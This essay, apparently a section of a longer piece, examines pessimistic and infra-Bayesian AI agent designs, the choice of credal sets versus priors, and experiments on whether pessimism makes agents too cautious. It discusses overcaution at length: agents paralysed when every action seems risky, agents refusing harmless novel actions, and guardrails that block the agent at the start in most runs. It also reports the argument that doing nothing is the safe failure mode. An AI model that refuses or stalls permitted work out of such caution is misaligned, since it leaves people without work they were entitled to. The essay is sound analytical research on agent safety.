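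A credal set can also reflect the designer's attitude to risk. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed judging each action by a weighted average of its worst and best expected values. Kosoy has shown that this rule reduces to maximin with a different set. In the room with one door, let p range from 0.2 to 0.9, and give the worst and best cases equal weight. Entering is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so the agent enters. A maximin agent whose range is 0.55 to 0.9 does the same. Someone told only this second range couldn't know whether its designer had better evidence or was less cautious.

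A designer could accept this and choose the set for its effects. Kosoy mentions an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, virtually any guarantee a designer might want corresponds to some infra-Bayesian hypothesis. According to the theorem, an agent that optimises for that hypothesis satisfies the strongest version of the guarantee it can. A designer could then start with the guarantee and derive the set. This makes the framework very flexible, but for the same reason a designer can't use it to decide which guarantee to want.

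### How decision theorists choose a set of priors

The best-known foundation for the maximin rule is a theorem that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989. They showed that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, that person chooses as if maximising the lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. The theorem derives the set from the preferences, so a designer whose agent has no preferences yet would have to supply the set another way.

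Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, deny that such a set represents beliefs. They use another of Ellsberg's urns, with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet that pays 10 on black has an expected value of 3.33, and the same bet on red has a lowest expected value of 0. The player can also pay 3 in advance to make yellow win as well. Paying the fee and betting on red is then worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67, since two thirds of the balls are red or yellow. Paying the fee and betting on black has a lowest expected value of 3.33 − 3 = 0.33. The best plan is therefore to pay the fee and bet on red.

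The player then learns that the ball isn't yellow, and may choose between black and red. Under the plan, a player who paid the fee bets on red, while one who never had the chance to pay bets on black. Both have the same information about the same urn, and the fee can no longer affect what either wins. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this as the familiar mistake of letting a sunk cost influence a decision, and argue that beliefs should change only in response to facts.

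Kosoy and Appel designed their method of updating to keep the agent to its plan, so this criticism applies to it. They would consider following the best plan a virtue. But choosing a credal set does differ from choosing a prior in this respect, because a set updated this way depends on the agent's goals as well as the evidence.

Other economists avoid the conflict by restricting which sets are allowed. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider require a set to be "rectangular", which means that if you combine one member's probabilities for the news with another member's probabilities after the news, the result must also be in the set. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the set for the three-colour urn isn't rectangular if the news is whether the ball is yellow. In one member, all 80 uncertain balls are yellow, so the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3. In another, all 80 are red, so a ball that isn't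 yellow has a 1/3 chance of being black. Combining them gives black a probability of 1/9. A rectangular set would have to include this distribution, even though everyone knows that a third of the balls are black.

*Economics and Philosophy* published a version of the critique in a 2009 special issue with several replies, including one from Gilboa, Schmeidler and Andrew Postlewaite. In another reply, *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that economists have not explained Ellsberg's choices as rational responses to ignorance, but still wants to keep the credal set. Following Truman Bewley and Peter Walley, who developed theories of imprecise probability, Nehring takes the set to contain every prior a person could reasonably hold. The person firmly prefers one option to another only if all these priors agree, and updates each prior by Bayes' rule. This avoids the trouble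 with sunk costs but leaves many choices undecided, so a further rule is needed to settle them.

Nehring illustrates the problem with a version of Pascal's wager. A secular life is worth −10 if God exists and 0 otherwise, and a religious life is worth 9 if God exists and −1 otherwise. Blaise considers both 0% and 10% reasonable probabilities that God exists. Nehring doesn't apply the maximin rule to this case, but under that rule the choice depends on the highest probability Blaise considers reasonable. At 10%, the two lives tie, each with a lowest expected value of −1. If the upper limit were 5%, the secular life's lowest expected value would be −0.5, and maximin would favor it. If the limit were 20%, that value would fall to −2, and maximin would favor the religious life. Blaise can hardly tell from his murky evidence which upper limit is right.

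The credal set does better when there are many rival gods. Each faith now gives its followers a payoff of −11 if a different god exists. Choosing a particular faith over a secular life makes sense only if its god has a probability above 5%. If there are more than twenty faiths and the evidence for each is the same, they can't all have more than 5%, so Nehring's Blaise concludes that he has no good grounds for choosing any of them. A Bayesian who treated the faiths equally would agree. Nehring argues more broadly that a robust choice may properly depend on which other options are available, a dependence that no single prior can produce.

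Al-Najjar and Weinstein prefer to explain caution by the presence of better-informed people. They quote the mathematician Émile Borel, who held that the true probability of an event is the one on which all the best-informed people agree. If such people exist and may act against one's interests, caution is sensible, and game theory can describe it without sets of priors. Borel's idea also suggests choosing a set that covers the whole range of these people's judgements when they disagree. A designer could then check the set against those judgements, though there may be no well-informed people to consult about a door that nobody has gone through.

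In *Rejoinder*, a later reply, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. They credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing this weakness. So neither side of the debate has a general method for choosing its starting point.

### The prior that remains in each agent

All three pessimistic designs still depend on a prior. In Cohen and Hutter's agent, the safety bound depends on c_E w(μ), the prior weight of the punishing model. In the earlier example, this weight was 1 in 100,000, and β = 0.9999995 kept the chance of failure to 5%. If another designer chose the same β with a prior that gave the punishing model a weight of 1 in a billion, the bound would guarantee nothing. Cohen and Hutter note that their theorem works for any list of models that contains a punishing twin of each of its members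 for the events in question. A designer can meet that condition without choosing weights, but needs the weights to know how high to set β.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent depends on the choice of programming language, which determines K(E), the length of the shortest program that recognises an event E. If a different universal machine makes that program 10 bits longer, the penalty L must be 1,024 times larger, apart from any change in the constant C. Ebtekar and Cohen present their universal prior as a way to handle Knightian uncertainty while remaining fully Bayesian, instead of taking the worst case over several priors. Their approach moves the caution from a set of priors into a single prior, which is the reverse of what the critics describe.

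An infra-Bayesian agent's behavior depends on its prior over laws and on how the designer groups environments into laws. As with a prior over ordinary environments, the weights hardly matter in the long run if the class of laws is countable and learnable and every law has positive weight, but this does not hold when there are traps.

A proof that small errors in a credal set do little harm in some useful class of environments with traps would be strong evidence that sets are a better starting point than priors. The room with one door can't belong to such a class, because moving a from 0.49 to 0.51 sends the agent through the door. A method for deriving sets from checkable facts would also support starting with sets, if designers using it independently produced agents that behaved alike. Until then, an experiment could compare the two approaches. Some designers would write priors and others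 credal sets for the same tasks, without knowing where the traps were. The experimenters could then measure how often each group's agents fell into traps and how much reward they gave up to avoid them.

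## Whether pessimism makes agents too cautious

Pessimism can reduce an agent's reward in three ways. It can paralyze the agent when every available action has some plausible bad outcome. It can prevent learning when the agent never tests an option that would have turned out well. It can also rule out harmless actions just because nobody has tried them. These problems have different remedies, and an agent may have one without the others.

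### When every action could end badly

Cohen discusses paralysis in *Safety cases for Pessimism*, which outlines a pessimistic agent that developers might train with ordinary machine learning. An adversary learns a world-model from the agent's experience. It makes the agent's rewards in the model as low as it can, but the model must still fit the data almost as well as the best one available. The agent then trains inside this model. The agent becomes more pessimistic if the designer allows a worse fit. If the adversary can find a plausible way for each action to end badly, the agent can't act.

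Cohen's example of a useless fear is that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. An adversary with enough freedom could choose a similar hypothesis about walking or staying at home. A mentor can supply records of people who took ferries on Tuesdays and came to no harm, which would rule out the ferry hypothesis. But such records only help with things somebody has already tried.

Cohen also suggests finding ways to make the bad models more complex, so that the designer can turn the pessimism down. Suppose the ferry model is 20 bits longer than the best model, and the adversary may only use models up to 15 bits longer. The agent can then take the ferry. But the agent will also ignore a real hazard that takes 20 extra bits to describe, because the limit excludes models by length, whether or not they are true.

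Cohen thinks a promising remedy is to make the agent pessimistic only about certain questions. It could assume the worst about "Am I telling a lie right now?" while remaining risk-neutral about ferries. This would remove most of the needless caution. But the designer has to choose the questions, whereas Cohen and Hutter designed their 2020 agent to avoid dangers that nobody could list in advance.

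Cohen's last defence is that an agent that is too pessimistic fails gracefully instead of catastrophically. This assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is true for a chatbot that declines to answer but less true for a car that stops in the fast lane. Even where doing nothing is safe, the owner of an agent that does nothing has a strong reason to reduce its pessimism.

### Options the agent never tests

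*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives a simple example of how pessimism can stop an agent from learning which action is better. The agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, with rewards of 0.1 and 1. It initially estimates both rewards as 0, always takes the action with the higher estimate, and breaks ties at random. If it tries the worse action first, its estimate for that action rises above 0 while the other stays at 0, so it never tries the better one. This happens with probability 0.5, and would happen with probability 0.9 if there were nine poor actions and one good one.

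Cohen and Hutter gave their agent a mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. The mentor can demonstrate the better action, but a very pessimistic agent needs many demonstrations. Suppose one of its models has a weight of 0.1 and predicts that some routine action causes irreversible disaster 1% of the time. With γ = 0.999, taking this action at every step for a reward of 1 is worth only about 0.09 under that model, so the agent avoids taking it regularly. Each harmless demonstration multiplies the model's odds by 0.99. With β = 0.99, the model is certain to stay in the agent's set until its weight falls below 0.01, which takes about 240 demonstrations. With β = 0.9999995, the level in the earlier safety example, it takes about 1,200. If the predicted risk were 0.01%, both counts would be about a hundred times larger.

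When presenting the design to other researchers, Cohen acknowledged that it was unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to trust. Such an agent might always defer to its mentor in practice, because the theorem that deferring becomes rare doesn't limit how long that takes.

### Harmless things that nobody has done

An agent may act freely and learn well in familiar situations, yet still refuse everything unfamiliar. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent has this limitation because it can't tell good novelty from bad. It may be unable to reach outcomes that require superhuman performance that no mentor can achieve.

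In a game with a visible score, "the score is higher than ever before" is an event that a short program can recognise, and it happens again every time someone breaks the record. The mentors must set the first record or the first few dozen, depending on the size of the penalty L. The agent may then surpass them, so this event alone doesn't limit it to the mentors' level forever. But a large L also covers other events with short descriptions, such as "the score has just passed 1,000", and each may need its own precedent.

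Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe. This would give the agent more precedents to follow. It would also move much of the original problem to the mentors, since someone would have to show that a capable system was safe before using it as a mentor.

They also note that an agent can be optimistic about opportunities and pessimistic about dangers only if its designers make further assumptions about the environment. In the room with one door, the agent has no way to tell an opportunity from a danger. A designer who knew that all dangerous doors were red could let the agent explore the green ones.

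### The stroke and the meteor

Infra-Bayesian agents assume the worst only within each law, so the usual objections to worst-case reasoning apply to them differently. In an online discussion, a reader objected that in the worst case anyone might die of a stroke in the next few seconds, but people don't choose plans by how well they would do in that case. Kosoy replied that the agent has a prior over many laws, one of which can cap the probability of a stroke, and that the agent would learn that law and plan accordingly.

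Suppose that each hour an agent can either work, for a reward of 1 at the end of the hour, or take 0.1 at once. One law sets no limit on the chance of a fatal stroke, so in the worst case the agent dies during the first hour. Working then earns nothing, while taking the quick reward earns 0.1 once, which is worth 0.0001 over a lifetime with γ = 0.999. A second law limits the chance of a fatal stroke to 1 in 100,000 per hour. Under this law, always working is worth at least 0.99 and always taking the quick reward about 0.1. The agent therefore works if the second law has a weight above roughly 1 in 9,000. The first, fatalistic law has little influence because the worst-case value under it is almost zero whatever the agent does.

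Another reader described a bandit game in a world where a meteor might smash through the ceiling at any time, and wanted the agent to ignore the meteor. Appel answered that something similar already happens. For example, the agent might give 95% weight to a law under which the game behaves normally, and 5% to a law under which anything may happen, including the meteor. If lever A yields a reward of 0.8 and lever B yields 0.5 in the normal game, and the meteor reduces both to 0, their average values are 0.76 and 0.475. Both are 5% lower than in the normal game, so the agent still prefers A. Appel noted that a hypothesis in which a meteor brings bliss to everyone wouldn't affect the agent's choice either, because it also gives every action the same score.

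The reader objected that a meteor wouldn't make all actions equal, since tearful goodbyes, for instance, might keep some of their value. The table includes two plans of this kind, with made-up values.

| Plan | Normal game | Meteor | Average at 95% and 5% | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull lever A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.760 | 0 |
| Pull lever B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.475 | 0 |
| Call your parents, then pull lever A | 0.799 | 0.05 | 0.762 | 0.05 |
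| Say goodbye all day | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.099 | 0.08 |

With the 95% and 5% weights, the agent makes a quick phone call and then plays the game. It loses almost nothing by calling if there is no meteor, so the call is worthwhile even though a meteor is unlikely. A whole day of goodbyes would be the best plan only if the meteor law had a weight above about 96%.

The last column shows full Knightian uncertainty, where the agent puts the normal game and the meteor into a single law and gives them no weights. The agent then says goodbye all day, every day, however rare meteors are. Appel agreed that the reader was right about this case.

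Appel's reply therefore depends on the meteor having its own law, with its own weight in the prior. It also covers only disasters that strike largely regardless of what the agent does. An agent can avoid a trap, so a law that describes one still affects its choice, but only in proportion to the law's weight. Because the prior gives unlikely laws little weight, it keeps unlikely disasters from paralysing the agent but also gives weaker protection against unlikely traps.

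### Low regret with little reward

An infra-Bayesian agent can also have low regret and still get little reward. Its regret is measured only against the best worst-case value under a law, so if more reward is available in the real environment, the agent can miss all of the extra without increasing its regret.

Aryal and colleagues give an example in their May 2026 paper on the first working infra-Bayesian learner. At each step, the first of two levers pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent knows these ranges but not how the probabilities arise, and an adversary may choose new ones at every step. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of 0.4. If the first lever pays 0.7 and the second 0.4 forever, the agent has no regret under its law, although it earns 0.3 less per step than it would from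 the first lever.

Even if the agent could see that the first lever kept giving higher rewards, it would not switch. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct under Knightian uncertainty, because an adversary could make the first lever look attractive and lower its reward once the agent chose it. By staying with the second lever, the agent loses at most 0.3 per step relative to the better lever, while an agent committed to the first could lose 0.5. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed ranges would also start with the second lever, but it could learn to switch if it assumed fixed probabilities.

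The worst-case value is a lower standard for measuring regret than the best action in hindsight, but learners can meet it. Appel and Kosoy point out that earlier work rules out the best action in hindsight as a general standard, because for some tasks with adversarial environments, any learner's regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length.

As in the guessing game, a richer list of laws raises the standard. If the first lever always pays at least 0.6, an agent that has learned this law earns at least about 0.6. Whether an agent earns too little therefore depends heavily on which laws it considers, provided it can test them with little loss.

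### What experiments have found

Cohen and Hutter trace earlier work on extreme pessimism to Heger's 1994 algorithm for maximising the worst possible return. In 2003, Gaskett found in experiments that pessimism this extreme did more harm than good. Such an agent assumes the worst outcome of chance events as well as the worst model. It would prefer a certain reward of 0.1 to a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.999 and otherwise 0, even if it knew the odds exactly. Cohen and Hutter's agent averages over chance within each model and would take the gamble, so Gaskett's result isn't direct evidence against it.

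Gaskett also tested a milder rule, in which the agent assumes a fixed probability of taking the worst action instead of the best at each future step. Suppose a short path runs along a cliff for ten steps and leads to a reward of 1, while a safe detour is worth 0.8. If the agent assumes a 1% chance of taking the worst action at each step, the path is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and the agent takes it. At 10%, the path is worth about 0.35, and the agent takes the detour.

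*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) explains why an intermediate level of pessimism may be best when an agent must learn only from existing data. Pessimism reduces errors from overestimating the value of actions but adds errors from underestimating it. The paper's algorithms therefore have a parameter that ranges from no pessimism to full pessimism.

Aryal and colleagues measured both kinds of error in what they call a trap bandit. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the 0.7 lever also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to the two kinds of world, while the Bayesian agents start with a prior. The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with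 the Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value. Regret is the loss compared with the best policy for the true world.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 0.650 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0 |
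| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 0.015 |

When most worlds are risky, pessimism helps a designer a lot, but only if they would otherwise have chosen a bad prior. When most worlds are safe, it leads to high regret. Pulling the wrong lever in a safe world loses 0.4 reward on average, so a regret of 39.6 means 99 wrong pulls, and the results imply that each run had only 100. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which lever gives more reward but then avoids it, because that lever is the dangerous one in a risky world.

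This agent does almost perfectly when judged by the worst case over the two kinds of world. No policy can guarantee more than about 0.3 per pull, and the agent earns roughly that. The regret of 39.6 appears only because Aryal and colleagues also compared its earnings with the reward available in the safe world.

Despite its name, the trap bandit contains no traps in the strict sense. The problem is stateless, so no pull affects what later pulls can earn. An agent that has just lost 1,000 can still earn as much per step as before. The experiment shows how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious when losses are large, but it does not test permanent losses.

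*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, April 2026) tested an adjustable form of pessimism on language models. A small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote up to 512 answers to each question. A second model, called a reward model, scored the answers, and the system chose the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers helps at first, but it also raises the chance that the system will find a bad answer that the reward model overrates. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy peaked at 78.9% and fell to 71.2% with 512 answers.

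Yu and colleagues then trained a third network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they used its error as a penalty. A weight λ sets the balance between the reward model's score and the penalty, from only the score at λ = 0 to only the penalty at λ = 1.

| Penalty strength λ | Best accuracy for any number of answers | Accuracy with 512 answers |
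|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

A weak penalty had little effect, and the strongest was slightly too strong. Raising the penalty from 0.8 to 1 lost 1.2 percentage points with 512 answers, far less than the 9.8 points lost by using no penalty. On two harder sets of problems, the strongest penalty, which ignores the reward model, did best. With 512 answers on BigBench-Hard, accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 22.1% with the penalty alone, and 11.0% with both. On MATH-500 the figures were 8.5%, 11.9% and 10.1%. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model becomes less reliable on harder problems, so the system loses less by ignoring it.

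These results are encouraging, but the task suits pessimism. The system always has an answer to give, so caution can't paralyse it, and a bad answer doesn't affect the next question. Familiar answers also tended to be good. In one example, a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first of 1,000 by the reward model's score, but 996th with the penalty. The same penalty would have lowered the score of a correct answer that looked unusual.

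### Adding an irreversible step

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that combines adjustable pessimism with permanent harm. An agent chooses among ten levers and can make at most 25 pulls in its life. It can see which of ten features each lever has, but not which features are rewarded. A lever's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and individual rewards vary around that average. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the agent's life ends. Levers with higher average rewards are therefore more dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

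A guardrail forbids a lever if at least one plausible list gives it a probability of exploding above C. A number α determines which lists count as plausible, and a lower α admits more. If the guardrail forbids all ten levers, the agent's life ends there without an explosion.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 lives for each setting. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so explosions were rare and reward was low. Explosions were frequent when α was near 1 because the guardrail rejected very little. Accepting more risk raised reward up to a point, but when C was 0.1, reward fell again at high α because too many agents died early. At middle values of α, the guardrail performed slightly better or slightly worse than one that averages over the lists.

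In this set-up, the pessimistic agent is paralysed from the start in about 57% of lives and never pulls a lever. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely. Guaranteeing that the true list stays in the plausible set with probability 95% requires α to be below about 0.00005, and the set then starts with all 1,024 lists. The most alarming list for any lever is one on which all its features pay. The explosion threshold is about 4.1, so with C = 0.1 only levers with two features or fewer pass, and in those 57% of lives none of the ten levers does. A guardrail that averages over the lists passes levers with up to four features and stops the agent at the start in fewer than 1% of lives.

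Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Even with an arbitrarily large dataset, a simple theory that fits all the data might predict harm from harmless actions. They ask whether there is a bound on how much this hampers the agent, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

Their experiment can't settle whether pessimism makes agents too cautious. It has no mentor, the true list is always among the agent's hypotheses, and high rewards are always dangerous. Because every lucrative lever is risky, the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would refuse a lucrative lever that was safe.

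A decisive experiment could use buildings with many locking doors, some leading to better rooms and some to traps. Unfamiliar doors would be harmless about as often as familiar ones. Warning signs would be right most of the time, and a mentor would know part of each building. In some buildings, the true layout would be missing from the agents' hypotheses. The experimenters would run Cohen and Hutter's agent at several values of β, Ebtekar and Cohen's at several values of L, and infra-Bayesian agents with several ways of grouping environments into laws. They would approximate the designs that no computer can run exactly. They would compare all these agents with ordinary Bayesian agents whose priors give different weights to disaster.

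For each agent, the experimenters would record how often it entered a trap and how much reward it earned. They would also count the steps on which it did nothing or deferred, the good doors it never tested, and the harmless doors it avoided only because they were new. They could then use these counts to tell which of the three behaviors caused any loss of reward.

Almost any agent can avoid more traps by giving up reward, so a fair test compares the rewards of pessimistic and Bayesian agents that enter traps equally often. If the pessimistic agents earned more, their caution would be worth the reward it gives up. If they earned the same, a designer could get the same result by giving disaster more weight in an ordinary prior. Experimenters would need about 4,700 lives per setting to distinguish a trap rate of 1% from one of 0.5% by the usual statistical standards, which is fewer than Bengio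 and colleagues ran. The experiments should also include settings as strict as the safety theorems require, such as β = 0.9999995, because an agent that does well at β = 0.9 may still be useless at values strict enough for a safety proof to apply.
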